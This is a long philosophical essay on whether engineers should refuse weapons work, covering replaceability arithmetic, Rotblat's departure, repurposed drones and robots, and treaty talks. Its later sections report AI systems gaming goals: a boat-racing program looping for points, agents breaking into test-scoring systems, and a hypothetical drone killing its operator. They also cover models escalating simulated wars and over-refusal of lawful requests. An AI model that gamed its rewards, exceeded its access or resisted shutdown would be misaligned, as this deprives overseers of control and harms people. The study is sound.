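Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", discusses a scientist much like George. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but says, truthfully, that somebody else will do his job if he doesn't. Glover points out that people could use this excuse to defend almost anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant. Few of us would accept the excuse from them, but explaining what is wrong with it is harder, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their results.

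Glover separates the claim that an act makes too little difference to matter from the claim that it makes no difference at all. To test the claim about small differences, he imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves believing that he has harmed nobody, although together the bandits have again taken all of the villagers' lunch.

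Glover concludes that an act can do a fraction of a harm even when nobody could notice that fraction by itself. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Each bandit took 100 of the 10,000 beans, so he did a hundredth of the harm, which is as bad as stealing one whole lunch. Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, later made the same point with an example described in the New Statesman (2025). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and the victims end up in agony.

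The principle matters for weapons because large teams build them. Suppose 500 engineers each make a small improvement to the software of a drone that goes on to kill 1,000 civilians. No engineer could point to a death that her own improvement caused. But if the improvements contributed equally, each engineer's share would be two deaths, which she couldn't dismiss as nothing.

But the principle of divisibility doesn't answer George's older colleague. It shows that small contributions count, while the colleague's point is that someone else will make the same contribution if George refuses. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps a bean, but only if no other bandit takes his place.

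A common response is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects this because a full description of George's choice has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would replace him. The result would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if everyone in exactly George's position took the job, the weapons research would be no worse than if they all declined and their replacements did the work. Leaving out the replacements would give a more comfortable answer, but the same kind of reasoning could be disastrous for a country that ignored how its rivals would respond, since it might disarm alone and be destroyed.

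Glover thinks the scientist's excuse often fails because replacing one person with another usually changes something. By refusing, the scientist might influence colleagues who respect him, and he would be free to do more useful research. But these effects don't always favour refusal. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, and accepts that on consequentialist grounds he might be right to take the job.

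### What a refusal averts

The replaceability argument can be put in a formula. Suppose that a designer's version of a weapon would do harm H. If she refuses, another builder steps in with probability r, and his version does harm H′. The expected harm after her refusal is r times H′, so by refusing she averts:

H − rH′

Suppose harm is measured in civilian deaths. Three cases show how much depends on r and H′:

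| Harm if she builds it (H) | Chance of a replacement (r) | Harm if he builds it (H′) | Harm her refusal averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 120 | −14 |

With a 90 per cent chance of an equally harmful replacement, her refusal averts an average of 10 of the 100 deaths. If a replacement is certain, it averts none. George's situation resembles the last row, because the other chemist is keener and will do more harm. In that row, an average of 0.95 × 120 = 114 people die if she refuses, 14 more than if she doesn't. With these harms, refusing increases the average number of deaths whenever r is above 100/120, or about 0.83.

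A small error in r, the probability that someone else will build the machine if a designer refuses, can greatly change how much harm refusing is expected to prevent, and few designers could tell an r of 0.9 from an r of 0.99. If both versions of the machine would do 100 units of harm, refusing prevents an expected 10 units when r is 0.9 but only 1 when r is 0.99.

The totals also don't show who dies. MacAskill argues that a job in a harmful industry need not wrong anyone if every supposed victim would be at least as badly off with the replacement. Jim's case is like this, since the man he shoots would have died anyway. But MacAskill notes that taking a job often changes who suffers. Her drone might mistakenly kill 100 people in one town, while her replacement's would have mistakenly killed 120 in another. Taking the job would save 20 lives overall, but the 100 people her drone killed would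 otherwise have lived. MacAskill can still excuse some such harms if they are unintended side effects of doing much more good, but that defence is harder to make for a weapon whose purpose is to kill.

### Delay, example and complicity

Finding a replacement may take time. Suppose the drone would kill 10 civilians a month during the last ten months of a war, and finding another designer would delay it by three months. H′ then falls from 100 to 70. If r is 0.9, her refusal averts 100 − (0.9 × 70), or 37 deaths, nearly four times as many as before. But if the war lasts long enough for either version to be used for ten months, the delay only postpones the deaths. A designer who expects peace soon, or a treaty, therefore has more reason to refuse than one who expects a long war.

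Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that comparing a worker with one replacement is too simple, because the replacement leaves a job that someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. If the person who takes over a drone project comes from a missile company that can't replace him, the refusal slows missile development, but if he comes from a hospital, patients may be worse off. Either way, the designer who refused can do other work, perhaps building companions.

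Refusing can also set an example. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of persuading a designer elsewhere to turn down a similar job, and that refusal would avert 10 deaths. The example would then avert only 0.2 deaths on average. Williams thought that George was too obscure to influence anyone, and that other chemists had probably made up their minds. Glover agrees that most people's refusals attract little attention, but says that a refusal by someone like the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have a large effect.

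Glover adds that setting an example can sometimes start what he calls a spiral. When people begin to sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Each refusal might similarly make weapons work less respectable and the next refusal easier. This is a reason to refuse publicly, but because nobody can predict when a spiral will start, it gives little reason to expect any particular refusal to work.

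A designer who refuses also gives up her influence inside the laboratory. She can't argue for a longer test or object when a commander asks for the approval step to be removed. The formula already includes some of this loss, since her safeguards would make H smaller than H′. But it covers only a single project, so it leaves out her say over the laboratory's next weapon.

Complicity is a separate concern from how much harm a person's actions add. Someone is complicit in a wrong if they knowingly help to bring it about. Suppose two gunmen are about to shoot the same innocent man, and either bullet would kill him. Neither gunman can save the man just by holding his own fire, but each is still a murderer if he shoots. So people can do wrong by taking part in something they could not have prevented.

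How complicit a person is depends on what they contribute and what they know. A chemist who makes a nerve agent more deadly is more complicit than the cook in the laboratory canteen, even if the cook would be harder to replace. People may also underestimate their own part. A critic of MacAskill, writing on an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog, observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their earnings but less responsible for the harm, because that responsibility is shared.

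### Refusing whatever the effect

Some people would refuse even if refusing changed nothing. Glover names this position after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. John Forge, who thinks it wrong to design any weapon, gives designers a similar reason to refuse, even if someone else might replace them.

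Glover objects that people who refuse in this way may keep their hands clean while others suffer for it. They remind him of a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an angel starts to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. It breaks, and she falls back in. Glover also thinks we confuse judging people with judging acts. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might admire his horror of killing and still think he chose wrongly. We would admire him much less if he explained that he had read Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

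This objection is strong when refusing makes things worse, as it does for Jim and in the last row of the table. But when r is 1 and the harms are equal, the designer gives up a salary by refusing and nobody else is worse off. The replaceability argument then shows that she can't save anyone by refusing, but it gives her no moral reason to take the job unless she would do some good with the money or the position.

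### Joining in order to restrain

A designer might instead take the job and try to make H as small as she can. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the German army. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Few people think he should have left to avoid being involved.

Most engineers, though, do not control their laboratories as Schindler controlled his factories. Glover considers a scientist who takes the chemical weapons job and works as slowly as he can without being dismissed. Glover warns that it is hard to deceive colleagues every day and stay honest elsewhere, and that the scientist may come to despise himself. Self-disgust matters even to a consequentialist, because people who lose their self-respect may stop trying to act well.

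Another difficulty is that the engineers a laboratory listens to are often the ones who make its weapons work. Suppose a replacement's drone would do 100 units of harm to civilians. A better engineer would make the drone 30 per cent more effective, and the harm it does, including by mistake, would rise in proportion. She would also add safeguards that cut the harm by a fifth, so her version would do 130 × 0.8, or 104 units. Despite her sincere efforts at restraint, civilians would be slightly worse off than if she had refused and the weaker engineer had taken over.

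In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Alex Turner describes his campaign inside Google against its Pentagon agreement. In his own time, he wrote red lines and oversight rules for government AI contracts, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed them. By his account, Google signed the agreement without ever evaluating his proposal. His failure is a warning to anyone who takes a job assuming that managers will listen, though one case doesn't show that restraint from inside is hopeless.

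A designer who joins a weapons laboratory can justify each new compromise by the influence she hopes to have later. She can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what would make her leave, such as the laboratory dropping an agreed test.

### Refusing together

Suppose only two engineers could build a weapon, and each would build it if the other refused. Each can truthfully say that her own refusal would make no difference. But if both refuse, they prevent all 100 deaths, because nobody else can build the weapon. Both engineers could therefore apply the formula correctly and still build a weapon that they could have stopped together.

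They could escape this by each promising to refuse if the other does. Such a promise risks little, since neither has to give up the job unless the other does too. It works only if nearly everyone able to do the work makes it and they can tell who has broken it. The Google employees who got their company to leave Project Maven did something like this inside one firm, but they had no agreement with engineers at other companies.

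Even a group that can't include everyone may make each refusal more useful by lowering r. Take the earlier example of 20 organisations, each with a 95 per cent chance of abstaining. If a designer at one of them refuses, r for the other 19 is about 62 per cent, so if the harm is 100 whoever builds the weapon, her refusal averts 38. If each of the 19 had only an 80 per cent chance of abstaining, r would be nearly 99 per cent and her refusal would avert only 1.4. So a designer who wants her refusal to count has good reason to persuade others to refuse too.

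But a person who will refuse only if others do too has to decide what to do until they agree. If she builds the weapon while she waits, she is complicit. It seems better to refuse work that would be wrong in itself, and to organise with others over work whose harm depends on how many people do it.

### How likely a replacement is

Williams stipulates that a keener chemist is waiting, but George hears it from a man who wants him to take the job. Recruiters have an interest in making r sound high, and so does an engineer who wants the salary, so both should want better evidence than their own impressions.

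The best-known departure from a weapons programme is Joseph Rotblat's. He was a Polish-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British scientists working on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb. Rotblat explains in *Rotblat Account* that this removed his whole reason for being there, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

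The project tested a bomb the following July and the United States used two in August, so Rotblat's departure didn't stop it. We can't tell how easily the laboratory could replace him, because he doesn't say whether anyone took over his work or whether it slowed down. On such a large project, the others may have managed without a replacement. His leaving would have had the same result either way, but his case is a poor basis for estimating r for a small team that can't spare anyone.

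His colleagues' behaviour is better evidence. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail. Rotblat wrote that the reason people most often gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. If so many people stay after their original reason has gone, a project already under way will rarely run short of willing staff.

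Rotblat's refusal could hardly have set an example at the time, because the chief of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The security service had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. The chief admitted the file was worthless but still insisted on silence, so the official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. Military secrecy may also prevent other refusals from influencing anyone else.

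Rotblat had joined because he believed that Germany would build the bomb. That fear was reasonable during the war, but it turned out to be wrong. Even if a designer is right that her laboratory would replace her, she may be wrong that a rival country will build the weapon if her own doesn't. Evidence about one probability is little help in estimating the other.

The Pentagon's experience with Google and Anthropic suggests that r is high for suppliers, at least for those of general AI software. The White House's order to buy from many suppliers is in effect a policy of keeping r close to 1. These cases are weaker evidence about specialised parts that only one or two firms can make.

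To measure r properly, researchers would need records of the weapons jobs that people turned down, how long each stayed vacant, and what the replacement did. Without them, a designer can still look at the job market. MacAskill points out that morally controversial work often has to pay more because fewer people want it. If 200 qualified people have applied for a post, her refusal will probably change little, but if the post has been vacant for a year at twice the usual salary, she may be much harder to replace than the recruiter says.

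## How things made for one purpose come to serve another

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, a factory on an island sells artificial workers, which Čapek called robots, from a Czech word for forced labour. The factory's manager, Harry Domin, hopes that they will free people from work. When human workers riot over their lost jobs, people arm the robots to put down the riots. Governments then turn robots into soldiers and fight wars with them, and the factory keeps filling their orders. By the last act the robots have turned on humanity. As they surround the factory, its business manager says that demand had controlled production all along and the directors had only followed it.

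The forecast that designers would all refuse to build soldiers leaves out cases like that of Domin, who made his robots for a peaceful purpose. Even if every designer refused, armies might still get artificial soldiers by repurposing machines built for something else. Domin's case comes from a play, so it proves nothing about real factories.

### Adding a weapon

The simplest way to repurpose a machine is to attach something to it. The Chinese company DJI makes small camera drones that people buy to film weddings and landscapes. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, soldiers on both sides used these drones to find targets and to drop grenades on them. DJI said it strongly opposed attaching weapons to its products. In April 2022 it suspended sales in both countries, but the drones kept arriving because volunteers and dealers bought them elsewhere.

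Ukrainian workshops then did the same with racing drones, which hobbyists fly wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The workshops bought similar motors, frames and radios and built drones that crash into a target and explode. By 2024 Ukraine was making more than a million a year. DJI could object to what soldiers did with its products, but companies that sell small electric motors are not in much of a position to object to this use of them.

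On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police put an explosive charge on a remote-controlled robot they owned for bomb disposal, drove it close to him and killed him. The police chief said his officers had come up with the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. An officer controlled the robot throughout, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Its makers had built it to keep people away from explosions, but because it could carry a bomb, the police could also use it as a weapon.

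Some robot makers have tried to keep their general-purpose robots from being turned into weapons. In October 2021 Ghost Robotics, an American company, displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at an army trade show. A year later Boston Dynamics and five other companies (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter. They promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, to review customers' intended uses "when possible", and to look for technical features that could reduce the risk. They had a commercial motive as well as a moral one, since they feared that armed robots would make the public distrust all robots.

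Ghost Robotics did not sign the letter. Unitree, a Chinese company, did, but its robots are cheap and widely available. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers training in Cambodia showed reporters a robot dog that had a rifle on its back and looked very much like one of Unitree's. Unitree has said that it doesn't sell to the military, but the dog could still have been one of its robots, because an army can buy one through a dealer as easily as a family can. The companies that signed made promises only about their own conduct, and the letter gave them no control over what later owners did with the robots.

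### Moving an ability from one job to another

Sometimes a skill or method is adapted for a new purpose while the original product keeps its old one. In the 1990s the US Marine Corps adapted the shooting game *Doom II* to train soldiers. *Norn Attacks and Marine Doom* (Richard, 1998) describes how the Marines replaced the game's monsters with soldiers in uniform and had recruits play in teams of four. They allowed a player only one wound before death and removed the medicine packs that restored health. Players of the original game shot nearly everything that moved, but the Marines' version trained recruits to tell friends from enemies before firing, so in one respect it was more restrained than the original.

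Richard also tells a story about a companion turned soldier, which would be a perfect example if it were better supported. In 1996 the British programmer Steve Grand released *Creatures*, a game in which people hatched, taught and bred furry animals called norns. The norns had simulated genes, hormones and nerve cells, so they could learn and evolve, and many players became very fond of them. The game's intended purpose is clear, since Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) present it as home entertainment in their paper *Creatures*. According to Richard, Britain's defence ministry then commissioned the training of norns as pilots for the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft. In this account, the trainers bred only from norns that could keep the aircraft up, and after 400 generations the norns could fly it.

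The evidence that the game's technology was adapted for military aircraft is too weak to rely on. Richard, writing about death in virtual worlds, describes norns operating real aircraft, but nobody has shown that they did. Phelan (1998), in *Games*, talked to the game's creative director that September and mentioned unmanned military craft with artificial genes only as a theoretical possibility. Techdirt's *Giving games a little AI*, a short blog post, reports that the company was designing software to pilot fighters for the British government, but gives no source. The company may well have had such a contract. If it did, it would have applied the game's method of breeding and training to the aircraft rather than using the pets themselves.

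A later case of the same kind is better documented. According to the BBC's *What will future aerial dogfights look like?*, eight American companies entered AI programs in a three-day contest of simulated dogfights in 2020, and the winner repeatedly beat an experienced US Air Force pilot. It had learned by trial and error in a simulator, a method that researchers had made famous by using it to master video games and Go. In 2023 the Air Force revealed that an AI had flown a real F-16 through combat manoeuvres. The researchers who taught programs to play Go did not help build the AI that flew the F-16, but they had published their method.

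A chat model needs less adapting than that. Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download, under a licence that forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at army institutes, had trained a version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer military questions. They called it ChatBIT. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to enforce its licence on a model people had already downloaded. A few days later Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

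Scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory used two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models to plan battles in a military version of the game *StarCraft II*. They described the forces and terrain to the models and asked for a plan of attack. The models did better than the other AI agents in the test but lost more of their own troops. OpenAI had not trained the models for military command, but planning a battle, much like planning a wedding or a warehouse move, requires putting limited resources in the right places at the right times. A designer who makes a model good at planning in general therefore makes it somewhat good at planning wars, even if she doesn't intend to.

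### How helpful models behave in simulated wars

Chat models trained to be helpful and harmless can still escalate conflicts when making military decisions in simulations. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and his colleagues tested five models in simulated international crises. In each run a single model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model a polite assistant, so this training probably helps, though it didn't stop the other four from escalating.

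Max Lamparter and his colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams playing the same crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior changed a lot when the scenario changed.

In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The options included eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but no model ever chose one. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no time limit, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

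These results don't show that the models would start a nuclear war if they could. The models were playing characters in a crisis where nobody could die, and the strategy books and thrillers in their training data are full of leaders who refuse to back down. The companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones. A military headquarters would presumably ask a model for advice rather than let it make the decision. But a model advising an officer is also playing a role, and a company that has checked how its assistant treats customers has learned little about how it behaves in that role.

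The same models can refuse a large share of soldiers' questions. EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the military, had veterans of the US Army and special forces write questions that soldiers might legitimately ask, and tested 31 general models and three military ones on them. The highest refusal rate was 98.2 per cent, and the highest rate of evasive answers was 21.3 per cent. These maximums are a poor guide to the typical model, and EdgeRunner has an interest in showing that ordinary models are unsuitable for soldiers. In a separate 2025 study, most of the eight leading models tested refused requests that plainly violated the laws of war.

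A model has only the words of the request to go on. If a medic asks about blast injuries, it may refuse because the question mentions explosives and wounds. It may also help an officer choose what to bomb, because the officer can ask it to rank a list of buildings by "priority" without revealing the purpose.

Refusing too many lawful requests can also undo the good of refusing unlawful ones. Suppose soldiers send a model 1,000 requests, of which 50 are unlawful, and it refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful ones and 40 per cent of the rest. It will refuse 45 unlawful requests and 380 lawful ones, so 89 per cent of its refusals will obstruct legitimate work. The army will then look for a model that refuses nothing, and if it finds one, none of the unlawful requests will be refused. A designer who wants her model to refuse unlawful orders therefore has a strong reason to make it answer lawful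 requests, such as a medic's.

### Harm that nobody designed

So far, someone has always chosen the new purpose. But an agent can also do harm that neither its maker nor its user wanted, by finding a harmful way to reach a harmless goal.

Suppose a company tells an agent to get the highest score it can on a test, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected score. Working through the questions would give it 60 points, and breaking into the examiner's computer to read the answers would give it 95. If nothing in its goal counts against the break-in, it will break in, even without malice. The designer can subtract points for breaking in, but a penalty of 20 leaves that plan at 75 points, still more than 60. The penalty has to exceed 35 points, and the designer has to think of break-ins beforehand. She would also need penalties for bribing the examiner and for every other way of cheating,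 including those she hasn't thought of.

Some means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off, are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Geoffrey Hinton describes one case of it when he argues that a capable agent will see a need to survive.

Harmless examples are common, such as a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game in which boats scored points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The same problem developed more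 slowly in the companion apps that learned to keep lonely users talking.

Weapons designers have as much reason as anyone to fear that what they build will come to serve another purpose. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator because the operator sometimes refused it permission to fire. Many news outlets reported this as a real test. Hamilton later said that he had "misspoken" and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but its reasoning is sound and gives armies a selfish reason to be careful about what they reward.

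### War machines that people grow to love

Military robots can also come to serve civilian purposes. Rodney Brooks, whose group at MIT built the six-legged Genghis, helped to found iRobot, which made both the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a tracked robot. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan used PackBots to inspect roadside bombs, and when one blew up, it was often there in place of a person. In 2011 iRobot sent PackBots to Japan, where workers drove them into the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima to measure the radiation.

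Soldiers became attached to bomb-disposal robots, though nobody had designed the machines to be lovable. Julie Carpenter, then at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists for research completed in 2013. They described their robots as tools, but many had named them, sometimes after wives or girlfriends, and they reported anger or sadness when a robot was destroyed. Some said "poor little guy" or mentioned holding a funeral.

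They told Carpenter that none of this affected their decisions. She was less sure, and worried that a soldier who felt for a robot might hesitate to send it into danger, even though that is the only reason for having it. Twenty-three interviews can't settle the question, and people are poor judges of what sways them, but at least one anecdote supports her worry. The Washington Post reported in 2007 that an army colonel had stopped a test in which a many-legged robot cleared mines by stepping on them. By then the robot was dragging itself along on its one remaining leg, and the colonel called the test inhumane.

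The bomb-disposal robot has saved lives, served as a companion of sorts and, in Dallas, been used as a weapon. In 2000, anyone sorting robots into good and bad by their purpose would probably have approved of this one, and would have been mostly right.

### Whose purpose counts

A natural view is that a thing's purpose is whatever its maker intended. The American philosopher Amie Thomasson argues that makers' intentions determine what kind of thing an artefact is. On this view, a camera drone carrying a grenade is still a camera drone, but somebody is misusing it. The view accounts well for "misuse" and "malfunction", since people use both words to compare what a thing does with what it is supposed to do.

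Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, thinks instead that a thing's proper function is whatever earlier copies did that explains why there are now more copies. The function of hearts is to pump blood because creatures whose hearts pumped blood survived to have offspring, although nobody intended this. The account can apply to artefacts too. Suppose a workshop sold 1,000 racing drones to hobbyists in 2021, and in 2024 sells 50,000, of which 49,000 go to an army that crashes them into trenches. Although the design may hardly have changed and the owner may still love racing, the army's use now explains why the workshop makes so many, so a designer there who says she makes toys is deceiving herself.

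Millikan's account seems more useful here because it allows a purpose to change after the design is finished, and a designer can look for that change in her orders. It would also have helped Domin. On both accounts, the first few camera drones that soldiers armed were still for photography, since almost every copy at that point existed because people wanted to take pictures.

Users can change a design more directly. The American artist Myron Krueger made a friendly artificial creature called Critter, which followed visitors around on a screen. As Richard tells it, young men kept trying to destroy it, so Krueger gave in and reprogrammed it so that visitors could squash it until it burst, and a moment later it came back to life. One *Creatures* player ran a website devoted to torturing norns, and other players sent him death threats.

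A sufficiently capable agent might also choose its own purpose. Grand said in Salon's *The emotional machine* (2002) that designers could make machines that enjoyed their jobs, but that a really intelligent machine would have to be free to stop enjoying them. Nobody has built a machine that is free in that sense. If somebody did, its maker's intentions would determine its work only about as much as parents' hopes determine their child's career.

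### Spoons and drones

The interviewer also asked Grand about intelligent machines in the hands of bad people. He replied that bad people can do bad things with anything, and that "there are military applications for spoons". His reply expresses the view that artefacts are morally neutral. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends this view at length, arguing that values belong to people and that the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill" is correct as far as it goes.

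Pitt is right that a spoon can't be blamed for anything, but designers decide how much a product helps people with different aims. A spoon is useful for eating and almost useless for attacking a crowd. The Harpy, Israel's radar-hunting drone, is useful for attacks and has almost no peaceful use. A general chat model can help a good deal with both peaceful and violent aims. Neutrality is therefore better understood as a matter of degree, and a designer can reasonably ask how much easier her product makes the worst things people are likely to do with it. If all artefacts were perfectly neutral, designers would also deserve no credit for making companions, because a robot pet would be no better than a landmine until somebody used it.

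Grand also argued that artificial minds would add nothing new in kind. When a man on BBC radio warned him that there would one day be intelligent military machines, he answered that these already existed and were called pilots. (He regretted the remark, because the date was 11 September 2001.) But software that flies as well as a pilot would be easier to misuse. An air force could copy it instead of spending years training each pilot, and it wouldn't refuse an order or intervene as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai, when he landed his helicopter between the soldiers and the villagers.

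### Foreseeing harm without intending it

A maker of camera drones may say that she never meant anyone to be hurt, and many philosophers think this matters. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not intend. The act must not be wrong in itself, the harm must be neither the aim nor the means of achieving it, and the good must be large enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs an arms factory knowing that some neighbours will die may meet these conditions. A pilot who bombs the neighbours to frighten the government into surrender does not, even if he kills fewer people.

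Others may turn a camera drone into a weapon, but its designer doesn't need anyone to be hurt for her product to succeed. She would be happy if every buyer only filmed weddings. By contrast, a drone designed to hunt people works by killing them. This is the clearest moral difference between making a weapon and making something that others may turn into one.

Critics such as T. M. Scanlon think the doctrine rests on a confusion Glover warned of, between judgements of people and judgements of acts. Suppose two pilots bomb the same factory for the same good reasons, but one secretly enjoys the neighbours' deaths. He is a worse man, but it would be odd to say that only he should turn back. If Scanlon is right, a designer's good intentions matter when we judge her, but to judge whether she should sell the drone we mainly need to know what she can expect to happen.

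A designer's expectations change as evidence arrives. When DJI began selling camera drones, someone might have guessed that people would arm them. By early 2017 the Islamic State group was dropping grenades from such drones in Iraq, so DJI and its competitors knew it was happening. A maker can't keep treating a use as unforeseeable after it has been in the news for years.

Walzer adds to this doctrine a demand that soldiers accept some danger to spare civilians, and designers can apply it to themselves. Suppose a company sells a million drones and expects buyers to arm 100 of them, each of which will injure one person. A five-dollar part would halve the number of injuries. Fitting it to every drone would cost $5 million and prevent 50 injuries, at $100,000 each. A company that could afford this and declined would find it hard to claim that the injuries were merely a side effect of its harmless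 business.

### Making repurposing harder

Designers can discourage misuse of their products in several ways. A drone maker can write software that stops the drone from flying near airports or in a war zone. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers of its robot dog Spot to use it to harm or intimidate anyone. An AI company can keep its model on its own computers, as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon requires, so that it can watch for some violations and cut off a customer. Once a company has let people download its model, as Meta did, it can no longer do either.

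Software locks stop individuals and small gangs much better than they stop armies, because the work of defeating a lock can be copied. Suppose it costs $200,000 in skilled labour to defeat the lock on a drone. A jealous husband who wants to arm one drone will give up, but an army that wants 10,000 drones can pay the $200,000 once and copy the result, which comes to $20 a drone.

Physical limits are different because somebody has to overcome them again in every copy. A robot pet that weighs two kilograms and has weak motors can't carry a rifle, and an army that wanted it to would have to replace most of the robot. This may be the most reliable protection there is, and makers of small companions get it without extra work. But some robots need strength to do their jobs. Spot can carry 14 kilograms because its customers want it to carry cameras and sensors, and a home robot that can lift an old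 man out of the bath is strong enough to hurt him.

For AI models, the equivalent of weak motors is narrow ability. A model that can only talk about birdsong is useless to a targeting staff, but it is also a poor companion, because people want a companion they can talk to about anything. Makers of companions therefore have a commercial reason to build on the most general models they can get, which are also the ones that armies want.

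A safety feature can also be repurposed for attacks. DJI's drones broadcast their pilots' positions, and the company sold a receiver called AeroScope so that police and airports could find reckless pilots. In March 2022, Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were using AeroScope to locate Ukrainian drone operators and fire on them.

A lock also stops people from arming a product whether their cause is just or unjust. Many of the people who armed camera drones in 2022 were defending their towns against an invasion and had few other ways to hit the artillery shelling them. A perfect lock would have denied armed drones to both sides, but Russia, with far more aircraft and missiles, would have missed them less. A designer who makes her product impossible to arm makes that choice for every future owner, before knowing what wars they will face. It may still be the right choice for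 a robot dog sold to families, who lose nothing by it. It is harder to defend for a rugged quadcopter that might be the best weapon a besieged village can buy.

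## Whether states could make restraint binding

Restraint would have to bind governments, because they buy the weapons. A drone maker's software lock will not stop an army for long, and an engineer's resignation usually won't either. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

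### A treaty that one state can block

The CCW consists of a general agreement from 1980 and protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties choose which protocols to join, so a new one would bind only the states that accepted it. But they adopt protocols by consensus, so any party can block one. Russia can therefore prevent the others from adopting a protocol that it does not intend to join. The parties apply the same rule to agendas and reports, so one government can also hold up discussion of a proposal.

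The advantage of consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. A ban that Russia and the United States accepted would restrain far more weapons than a ban signed only by countries that don't make them.

The parties to the CCW have not put new limits on any kind of weapon since they tightened the rules on mines in 1996. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian, says the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. That is slightly too harsh, because the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

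### What the experts agreed in September

After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group adopted its text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Besides the working characterization of an autonomous weapon, the text contains:

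- a statement that the laws of war apply to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgment, so that attacks comply with the law
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, which require that people can understand how it will be used and what it is likely to do
- measures on responsibility and accountability

Much of this text restates existing law, and Turkey wanted it to do no more. In the United Nations transcript of the experts' last session, Turkey's delegate said the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control of a weapon.

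The draft had been stronger. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped the draft's references to ethics and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets set by AI before a strike. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

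### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

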